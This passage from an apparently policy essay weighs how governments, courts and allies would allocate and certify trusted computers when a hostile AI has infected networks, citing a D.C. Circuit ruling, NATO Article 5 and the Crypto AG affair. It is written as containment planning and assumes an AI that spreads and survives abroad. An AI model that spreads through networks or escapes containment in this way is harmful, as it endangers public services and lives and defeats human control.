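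Private owners of trusted machines could face the same pressure in a conflict with a hostile AI. An AI company might lend its auditors on condition that they never clear weapons computers, and the armed forces might respond by declaring the company's own computers infected. The company would struggle to challenge that declaration under the D.C. Circuit's approach. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake.

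Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts must distinguish genuine security judgments from pretexts. To do this for a finding of infection, a judge would need advice from auditors outside the department that made it. A body of certifiers under separate control would therefore help the courts as well as the legislature.

A water utility might do better in court than a software company, because people could die if the department disqualified the utility's computers. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed interference with military procurement during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither ruling settles whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the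 department's terms, because Hegseth chose to exclude the company instead.

### Allies and countries with no trusted machines

Treaties give little guidance on how many computers one country owes another. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires each member to help an ally under armed attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which sets no minimum. Self-interest may be a better guide at first. An AI that survives abroad can return, so giving clean consoles to a foreign network carrier may do more for containment than adding another console at home. The authority should treat a carrier's request for consoles as a containment claim, whatever the carrier's nationality.

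A request to keep foreign civilians alive is harder. Suppose a neighboring country has the same population and no trusted machines, and its services would fail as the earlier formula describes. Under the best split at home, the last machine prevents about 138,000 expected domestic deaths, while the neighbor's first machine would prevent about 645,000 deaths there. The home government could justify keeping that last machine only by valuing a foreign life at less than about a fifth of a domestic one. If it valued all lives equally, it would send the neighbor about 17 of its 100 machines.

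Most people think a government may favor its own residents to some degree, since they pay for it and have to obey it. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (Emanuel et al., 2021) proposed a limit for COVID-19 vaccines. A government could keep doses for its residents until their death rate from the disease had fallen to roughly that of a bad flu season, and should then share the rest. A country could similarly keep trusted computers until failures in its own services no longer threatened lives on a crisis scale. But in a long conflict it might never reach that point, and its neighbors would then get nothing.

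Some countries have a stronger claim because others caused their need. If a few governments shut down international networks to contain the AI, and a poor country's food imports stop as a result, those governments owe it relief for harm they chose to inflict. The country whose company built the AI could also owe relief, especially if its government knew the risk and allowed the work to continue.

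A country that receives foreign computers also has to trust whoever certified them. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in 2020. Any government offered American machines in an emergency would probably remember this case and might refuse the machines or keep them away from its most sensitive work.

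The donor could let the recipient choose machines at random and take some apart, but this would destroy hardware that both countries need. The donor could instead teach the recipient's engineers to audit machines the recipient already owns. This would use fewer of the donor's computers, but it would take its auditors away from work at home. Once trained, the recipient's engineers could also check the donor's machines.
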